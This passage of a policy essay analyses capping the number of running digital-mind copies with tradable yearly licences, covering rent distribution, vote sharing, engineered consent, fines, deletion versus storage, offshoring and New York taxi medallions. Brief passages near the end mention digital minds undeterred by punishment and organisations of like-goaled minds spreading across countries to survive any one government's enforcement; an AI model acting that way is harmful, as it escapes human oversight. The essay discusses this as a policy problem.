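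Trade also makes it harder for a government to take back the rent later, a problem economists call the transitional gains trap. Suppose a permanent copy licence yields $39,000 a year and sells for $780,000, its value at an interest rate of 5 per cent. A company that paid this price earns only an ordinary return, so if the government later takes a third of the income, the company loses about $260,000. The company that received the licence for nothing may have sold it years earlier and kept the whole gain. Byrne used Icelandic companies' spending on quotas to estimate that the trap was only partial by 2016, though the result is sensitive to the assumptions.

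Iceland charges companies a fee of 33 per cent of their fishing profits. In 2025, after a record 160 hours of debate, its parliament voted 34 to 23 to change how the state calculates the fee. According to WeAreAquaculture's *Iceland passes new fishing fee law within a divided country*, the government had concluded that the old calculation undervalued the catch, because companies sell most of their fish to processing plants they also own. It expected that using market prices instead would raise up to 10 billion krónur a year on top of the existing 10.2 billion. The industry said the higher fee would reduce investment and hurt coastal towns.

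A company that used licensed copies in its own business could understate their value in the same way. If the government auctioned licences every year, it would not have to measure anyone's profit, and companies would have no permanent rights to defend.

### Why a cap alone does not help the copies

Suppose copies keep their wages but have to rent their licences. A copy earns $40,000, pays $39,000 for the licence and spends the remaining $1,000 on hardware. Without a cap, it would earn $1,000 and spend it all on hardware. The cap raises its wage fortyfold but leaves it no better off. If it asked the licence holder for a lower rent, another mind would take its place.

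In a licence market, copies would therefore benefit from higher wages only if they also received licences or some of the money from them.

A minimum wage might not solve this problem. If every copy had to earn at least $40,000 a year, a company could refuse to make a copy unless it promised to repay $39,000 a year for having been made. The lawyer in Hanson's example already accepts that her copy may start life in debt.

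Copies could lose a government payment in the same way. Suppose the government auctions the licences, pays each copy $4,000 a year and divides the remaining money among humans. Each person would receive $700 instead of $780, and each copy would receive four times the cost of its hardware. But a company could demand the $4,000 from a copy in return for running it, and would then bid up to $43,000 for the licence, which would return the money to the treasury. To help the copies, the law would have to stop them from signing the payment away.

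A copy with its own licence could pay for its hardware by working nine days a year. If many copies chose to work less, employers would get less done and wages would rise. The allocation of licences would then affect how much the economy produces as well as who gets the money.

### When every copy counts as a head

An equal share for each human is hard to exploit, because a child who brought a family $780 a year would cost far more than that to raise. If digital minds matter morally, they should arguably get equal shares too, but copying a mind may cost less than the copy's share is worth.

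For example, suppose the government gives a share to every mind, including saved copies that are not running, and that storing a copy costs $10 a year. A company could store 300 million copies for $3 billion a year. Ignoring the 6 million copies at work, there would be 600 million minds, and each share would fall to $390. If the company controlled its copies' money, it would collect $117 billion.

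Other companies would do the same until a share was worth only $10. By then there would be 23.4 billion heads, and humans would receive $3 billion of the $234 billion. The companies would spend nearly all the rest on storing minds that nobody ran. Byrne describes the theory behind this result, rent seeking, in which people competing for a prize may together spend as much as it is worth.

The government could count only copies that are running. With 6 million licences, running copies would make up about 2 per cent of all heads. But if each licence covered a year of running at a standard speed, companies could use the same licences to run 600 million minds at a hundredth of that speed. To keep these slow minds from inflating the head count, the government could count each as a hundredth of a head. It could also fix the list of recipients before the scheme began, but then minds created later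 would never receive a share, however long they lived.

### Sharing a vote among copies

Shulman and Bostrom suggest a rule for elections under which people who copy themselves share their vote with the copies. The same rule could apply to licence income. If a woman made 99 copies, she and each copy would have a hundredth of a vote and receive $7.80 a year instead of $780.

If copies had to share the original's vote and income, nobody could gain either by making copies, so the government would not have to limit their number for this reason. The rule seems fair while the copies are nearly identical. But if a hundred share one vote, a copy that has lived separately for twenty years may disagree with the original about everything and still have only a hundredth of a vote. If it then makes nine copies of itself, all ten have a thousandth each. By contrast, a human has a whole vote however many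 children their grandparents had.

The rule also leaves out copies that companies make. A company has no vote to share, so its copies might not get one. If companies made most copies, millions of minds could live under laws they had no part in choosing.

Bostrom and Shulman suggest that copies from illegal mass replication might be given less political power than similar minds, to discourage people from making such copies. That reason is weaker for copies made legally under a cap. Six million copies with full votes could not outvote 300 million humans, but a company whose copies all voted the same way might decide a close election. Making copies wait eighteen years for the vote, as human children do, would delay the company but not add much to its costs, because the copies would support themselves by working.

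### The mind, its owner or its maker

Unlike a birth licence, which never has to be renewed, a copy licence lasts only a year, so whoever holds it can decide whether an existing mind keeps running. This is a strong reason to let the mind hold its own licence.

However, giving each copy a licence would achieve little if the law treated copies as property, because the licence would then belong to the copy's owner, as it would under grandfathering.

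The maker's claim rests mainly on the cost of training the mind. Bostrom and Shulman think the law might have to restrict an AI's ability to sell the valuable software it consists of. If any copy could sell further copies of itself, developers might not recover the cost of training and might stop paying for it. But this argument supports a fee for training, and the licence rent is much larger. Even if training cost $10 billion, 6 million copies could repay it with a single payment of about $1,700 each. The licence rent is $39,000 a year, and it exists only because of the cap.

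If the mind is an emulated human, the person whose brain it came from also has a claim. Many people would want a say in whether anybody copies them. But once a copy exists, it has its own interest in staying alive. The law could require the original's consent for each new copy and let each existing copy keep its own licence.

Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that closely related copies might share rights and responsibilities, for example in their intellectual property or reputation. A family of 1,000 copies could own 1,000 licences together. Joint ownership would give them more power to bargain with employers, but a majority of the family might vote to sell a licence that one member needed.

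Copies might deserve some of the rent even if they held no licences. Bostrom and Shulman argue that AI systems may be owed compensation for restrictions that protect the public. They mean restrictions on misaligned AIs (ones whose goals conflict with what people want) during the development of very powerful systems. A cap on copying also restricts minds to benefit others, so a similar argument could apply.

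### When a maker designs the consent

Owning its licence protects a copy only if the copy is willing to refuse a bad deal, but a company could design a mind that was happy to hand over its licence on its first day.

Bostrom and Shulman argue that nobody should make an AI work without its informed consent if the AI can give it. They add that consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult, because the AI's maker may have engineered the consent, or one unusually compliant mind may copy itself until its copies form "an enormous exploited underclass".

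Suppose 1,000 different minds could do the same job. Of these, 999 insist on keeping at least $20,000 of the $40,000 wage, and one is content with $1,000. If they were human, the compliant worker could take only one job, and employers would have to offer the others more. With digital minds, a company can fill all its positions with copies of the compliant one. Every copy consents, and the company never runs the minds that would have asked for more.

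The treasury might not want to stop this. If each copy kept $20,000, companies could bid only $20,000 for a licence instead of $39,000, and an auction would raise $114 billion less. A government that relied on the auction would therefore benefit financially from compliant copies.

Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to design an AI's motivations. In their earlier paper, they compare this with genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions, which would be more controversial than teaching them values. They see two differences. Programmers may have no natural design to fall back on, so they have to choose some preferences. Programmers might also be able to build a mind without hidden desires that conflict with those preferences.

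A developer has to give a digital mind some preferences, but that does not entitle the developer to choose the most profitable ones. Shulman and Bostrom were discussing minds that would support certain rights and privileges for humans, as part of a compromise meant to benefit both humans and digital minds, whereas a mind that gives its licence to its maker enriches only the maker.

Bostrom and Shulman want makers to design AIs that are likely to approve of having been created, and to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve. So if a licence came with a minimum standard of treatment, no copy should be able to waive it. This would protect a compliant mind from misery, but it would not settle whether a contented copy should receive more than $1,000. If more money would not improve its life, it has a weaker claim to the rent than a mind that wants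 things it cannot afford. Even so, its maker should not be able to keep the $39,000 merely by designing a mind that does not ask for it.

### Whether the objections to selling birth licences carry over

Sandel's worry about parents' love for their children does not apply when a company sells a copy licence. A large company is also unlikely to sell out of financial need, as a poor parent might. But if a mind is running under the licence, the sale may end that mind's life. The law could require the buyer to keep that copy running, or allow companies to sell only unused licences.

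A human who makes no copies gives up only income by selling their licence. Tobin's argument for distributing essentials equally gives little reason to forbid the sale, because people do not need to run digital minds to live well.

People might sell permanent shares too cheaply. A share that pays $780 a year is worth $15,600 at an interest rate of 5 per cent, but someone who urgently needed money might accept $5,000. Iceland did not begin by giving all its citizens equal shares, so we cannot tell from its experience how quickly such shares would end up with a few companies. The government could avoid the problem by paying people each year and forbidding them to sell future payments.

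The objections to selling birth licences apply most clearly to a mind that wants to copy itself. Like a woman who wants another child, it might sell a licence only because it was poor. Unlike her, it need not become too old, so if it sells this year's licence for $39,000, it can still copy itself next year if it can get another licence.

A mind may also need its own licence to keep running. If so, the case for forbidding it to sell its only copy licence is much stronger than the case for forbidding a woman to sell all her birth units, because the mind would have to stop while the woman would go on living. But a complete ban would prevent a mind from pausing for a year to earn $39,000. The law could allow such sales if the licence returned to the seller after a year and someone had a duty to restart the mind.

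## Enforcement: what to do about unlicensed births and copies

Under the Acid Rain Program, a power station that emits more than its licences allow gives up licences from a later period. A mother who has an unlicensed child can't do this under Boulding's scheme, because she receives her certificate only once and has no later allocation to give up. Since the child depends on her, the state also takes from the child most of what it takes from her.

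### Penalties that reach the child

Under China's one-child policy, parents were fined for unauthorised births. AsiaNews (2016) put the fine at three to six times a household's annual income per head, and reported that many families avoided it by never registering the child. Chinese children need household registration to use public schools and health care. The 2010 census found about 13 million unregistered people, but China Daily's *China working to register 'black' citizens* (2016) notes that this figure also includes people without birth certificates and orphans whose adoptions were unofficial.

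*Illegal births and legal abortions* reports that China's family planning rules contain no concept of an illegal child, but that local officials might not register these children or treat them equally until their parents had paid. Central guidelines had forbidden officials to withhold registration for this reason since 1988. The Christian Science Monitor's *As China ends one-child policy, illegally born kids ask* reported that some provinces were still doing so when the policy ended.

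De la Croix and Gosseries's scheme requires a fine that spares the children, but they don't explain how to design one. A state can at least guarantee the children schooling, health care and identity papers whatever their parents owe. Protecting the family's money is harder, but the state could wait until the child is 18 and then deduct the fine from the parents' wages or pensions. With interest at 5 per cent a year, a fine of $1,000 would have grown to about $2,400 by then. The child would grow up on the family's full income, but a debt due in 18 years probably deters fewer people than one due now.

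Taking the child away would be worse. Cohen, in *The Harm Principle and Parental Licensing*, defends the philosopher Hugh LaFollette's proposal to require a licence to raise a child, with the state placing an unlicensed parent's baby with licensed adopters. That licence is meant to protect children from bad parents. But a woman without a birth licence may be an excellent mother who merely lacks ten of the units she needs, so removing her baby would harm the child without reducing the number of births.

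### Retiring a licence for each breach

Heer proposes that for each unlicensed birth, the state buy one licence on the market and retire it, so that someone else has one fewer child. The state takes no action against the child born without a licence.

Suppose that in the market of 1,000 women, 50 of the 100 who had settled for three children have a fourth without a licence, and the state buys 500 units to make up for this. As with Boulding's grants, the price of ten units rises to $1,500, and another 50 women, who obeyed the law, have to stop at three children when they would otherwise have had a fourth. The purchase costs taxpayers $75,000.

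The same rule could apply to copies. If companies run 60,000 unlicensed copies on top of a full cap of 6 million, the wage falls from $40,000 to $39,400. If the state then retires 60,000 licences, the total returns to 6 million and the wage to $40,000. At $39,000 each, the licences cost $2.34 billion for each year the unlicensed copies run.

Taxpayers would pay this bill if the state bought the licences. If the state auctioned licences every year, it could offer 60,000 fewer and lose the same amount in revenue. If it gave 300 million people equal shares of the licences, it could issue 1 per cent fewer, and each person would lose $7.80. The companies that broke the rules should pay instead, but the state can fine only those it catches. If it found 3,000 of the 60,000 copies, it would have to collect $780,000 for each one found to cover the bill.

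The state also has to know how many licences to retire. If it finds 3,000 unlicensed copies and believes these are one in twenty of the total, it will retire 60,000 licences. If they are actually one in ten, only 30,000 unlicensed copies exist, and it will have retired twice as many licences as it should have.

Heer's remedy can also encourage more breaches. Without it, each unlicensed copy lowers the wage by a cent, so cheating becomes less profitable as it spreads. When the state offsets every breach by retiring a licence, the wage stays at $40,000 and the millionth unlicensed copy is as profitable as the first. If there were 3 million unlicensed copies, and law-abiding companies still bid $39,000 for a licence, the state would retire half of all licences at a cost of $117 billion a year. The remedy therefore suits a scheme in which breaches are rare for some other reason.

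### How large a fine would have to be

A company that runs an unlicensed copy saves $39,000 a year. If inspectors find 5 per cent of unlicensed copies each year, a fine of F costs the company 0.05F a year on average. To deter a company that cares only about its average profit, 0.05F must exceed $39,000, so the fine must exceed $780,000 per copy for each year of running.

A lower rate would not be enough even if inspectors could charge for all the years a copy had run, because a company could delete each copy after a year and make another, leaving inspectors only one year to find each one. They would have longer to find an unlicensed child. With the same 5 per cent chance each year, inspectors would find about 60 per cent of unlicensed children before they turned 18. If a licence cost $1,000, a fine of about $1,700 would be enough.

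A tighter cap raises the price of a licence, and with it the gain from doing without one.

| Copies allowed | Licence price per year | Fine needed if inspectors find 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 million | $9,000 | $180,000 |
| 8 million | $19,000 | $380,000 |
| 6 million | $39,000 | $780,000 |
| 4 million | $59,000 | $1,180,000 |

Hanson doubted that regulation could keep upload wages above ten times their unregulated level. In this example, that limit would be $10,000, the wage under the loosest cap in the table.

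If the fine is too low, it puts a ceiling on the licence price. A fine of $400,000 costs a cheating company $20,000 a year on average, so a company willing to cheat would pay no more than that for a licence. If most companies were willing to cheat, they would add unlicensed copies until the wage fell to $21,000. There would then be 7.9 million copies, almost a third more than the cap allows.

A very high fine may not deter either, because a company can't lose more than it owns. A company with $10 million in assets that ran 1,000 unlicensed copies would gain $39 million a year. If caught, it would owe $780 million and go bankrupt after paying a small part of that. The law could also make the company's owners liable, or the firm that rented it the computers.

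To collect a fine for an unlicensed copy, the state must know who made it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that every AI agent be registered when it is copied, with a record of the person or company that created it. China's experience suggests keeping registration separate from the fine, since people who expect to be fined when they register will try to avoid registering.

Fines might not deter some digital minds. Bostrom and Shulman point out that threats of personal punishment do not deter minds willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal. They suggest that penalties might have to target that goal or the people who created the minds.

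### What to do with the copy

If an unlicensed copy has no moral status, the state can delete it. That brings the number of copies back under the cap and harms only the company that broke the rules, whereas penalties for an unlicensed birth can also harm the child. But deletion alone is a weak penalty, because the company keeps what the copy has earned and can make another within an hour. The state would still need to fine the company.

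If the copy has moral status, deleting it may amount to killing someone who has done nothing wrong. The copy may even be the victim of the offence. Bostrom and Shulman write that pirating software can be tantamount to kidnapping when the software is a digital mind. But *Futures with Digital Minds* notes that some digital minds may not care about being switched off. Deletion would wrong them less, but a company that planned to break the cap could build minds with this attitude.

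Fining a company for making an unlicensed copy would harm the copy less than fining parents harms their child, because a copy that keeps its $40,000 wage can pay for its own hardware even if the company has no money left. But a fine of $780,000 gives the company a strong reason to delete the copy to destroy the evidence. The law could punish that deletion as a more serious offence than the unlicensed copying. It could also let companies that come forward before an inspection pay only the licence fees they owe, although this would weaken the deterrent.

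Fining the maker of an unlicensed copy still leaves one copy too many. The state could force the maker to buy a licence for it, which would be reasonable for a useful copy without moral status. But a forced purchase doesn't deter unlicensed copying, since a company that is caught pays only what it should have paid already.

A forced purchase lets an unlicensed copy keep running, but the company that sells the licence may have to stop a legal copy, because copy licences last a year and the cap is full. If copies have moral status, that would mean ending one mind to save another. Heer's purchases would have the same effect. When the state retires a birth licence, it prevents a birth, but nobody already alive has to die. To avoid stopping legal copies, the state could reserve licences for unlicensed copies as they become free when other copies stop for other reasons.

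An $800,000 fine, invested at 5 per cent, would yield $40,000 a year, enough to pay for the copy's licence and hardware for as long as prices stayed the same. The state could not also spend that money on offsetting the copies it had failed to find.

A fourth possibility is for the government to save the copy's complete state and stop running it, which frees its place under the cap. At $10 a year each, storing 60,000 copies would cost $600,000 a year, compared with $2.34 billion for retiring licences. Bostrom and Shulman recommend preserving today's most advanced AIs so that people can later revive them and improve their lives. They think spending about 0.1 per cent of an AI's running costs on this may be reasonable.

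Storing an unlicensed copy wastes a little money if the copy has no moral status, but if it does, storage interrupts an innocent life indefinitely. Unlike deletion, storage can be reversed, so the state should have a duty to restart stored copies as licences become available. It should also let a copy refuse to be restarted, a right that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers.

The state often won't know whether a copy has moral status, and a test for feelings might not settle it. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that an AI could be a person without being sentient if it had a sense of justice and its own conception of a good life. They do not believe current systems have either capacity. While a copy's status remains uncertain, storage seems a better default than deletion, because wrongly storing a copy would do much less harm than wrongly deleting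 it.

### Limiting the votes of illegal copies

Bostrom and Shulman suggest reducing the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, both to discourage such copying and to limit its consequences.

The penalty makes most sense when somebody makes copies to win an election, because it takes away what the maker wanted. It would also work against minds that want to spread a cause and do not fear fines. But a company that runs 60,000 unlicensed accountants wants their work and may not care whether they can vote. The penalty would hardly deter the company, and it would punish the copies for what their maker did, much as Chinese officials punished children by withholding registration.

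A fair rule would therefore apply only to copying on a scale that threatened elections, and would stop applying to copies once they had lived independently for some years. It should not reduce their protection from mistreatment, since copies without votes would find it harder to defend that protection.

### Copying in places without a cap

A company may be able to avoid the cap legally by running its copies abroad. Parents who give birth abroad usually want to bring the child home, but a copy can stay on a foreign computer and work for domestic customers over a network.

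If another country has no cap and hardware there also costs $1,000 a year, companies will run 3.9 million copies abroad in addition to the 6 million at home. The wage falls to $1,000 and the licences become worthless. The cap still limits the load on the home country's power grid and the number of copies that could vote there, but it no longer affects wages. If the copies have moral status, the cap may also have led companies to run millions of them in a place with no minimum standard of treatment.

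A government could require a licence for any copy that sells its work in the country, even if the copy runs abroad. But foreign companies could still export goods that unlicensed copies designed or manufactured. Fining individual makers of unlicensed copies may not help much either. Bostrom and Shulman warn that organisations made up of minds with the same goals could spread across several countries and survive action by any one country.

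They also think it undesirable for the most ethically concerned countries or companies to adopt rules so burdensome that they fall behind everyone else. They prefer countries to act together. An agreement would need to include every country where companies could run large numbers of copies cheaply. If it covered only the countries most worried about copying, much of the work would move to other countries.

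### New York's taxi medallions

New York's yellow taxis show how licences can lose value when competitors do not need them. A yellow cab needs a medallion, a transferable licence to pick up passengers on the street, and the city limits the number of medallions. There were 13,437 in 2013, when the price peaked at just over $1 million, and Fortune (2015) estimated that together they were worth well over $10 billion. Uber and Lyft then entered the market with app-booked cars that did not need medallions.

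New Yorkers took 13 million taxi rides in January 2013 but only 6.7 million in January 2019 (Brooklyn Eagle, 2025). The price of a taxi medallion fell to about $600,000 in 2016, and one sold for $241,000 in March 2017 (Business Insider, *New numbers show just how much New York's taxi cab owners have*). *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%* (AutoMarketplace, 2025) gives the latest price as $115,000 in October 2025, almost 90 per cent below the peak.

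Taxi revenue fell much less sharply at first, by 9 per cent in 2016. But a medallion's value depends on what is left after costs. If a taxi takes in $100,000 a year and costs $90,000 to run, a 9 per cent fall in revenue reduces the surplus from $10,000 to $1,000. The value of a copy licence would be similarly sensitive to wages if hardware costs took up most of what a copy earned.

Competition was probably not the only cause. *A Tale of Two Cities* finds that medallion prices in New York and Chicago were lower when more people used Uber and Lyft, but this is a correlation. The price in New York had risen from about $200,000 in 2002, partly because lenders made risky loans to buyers. Donnelly quotes a New York Times investigation in which nearly all of the hundreds of industry veterans interviewed said prices would have collapsed even without ride-hailing.

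According to the Brooklyn Eagle, the city relied on medallion sales for revenue and failed to regulate the lending. Thousands of drivers ended up owing far more than their medallions were worth, while the lenders avoided serious consequences. A government that sold permanent copy licences for $780,000 each would expose buyers to the same danger if copying moved abroad. If licences lasted a year, a buyer could lose at most the $39,000 paid for each.
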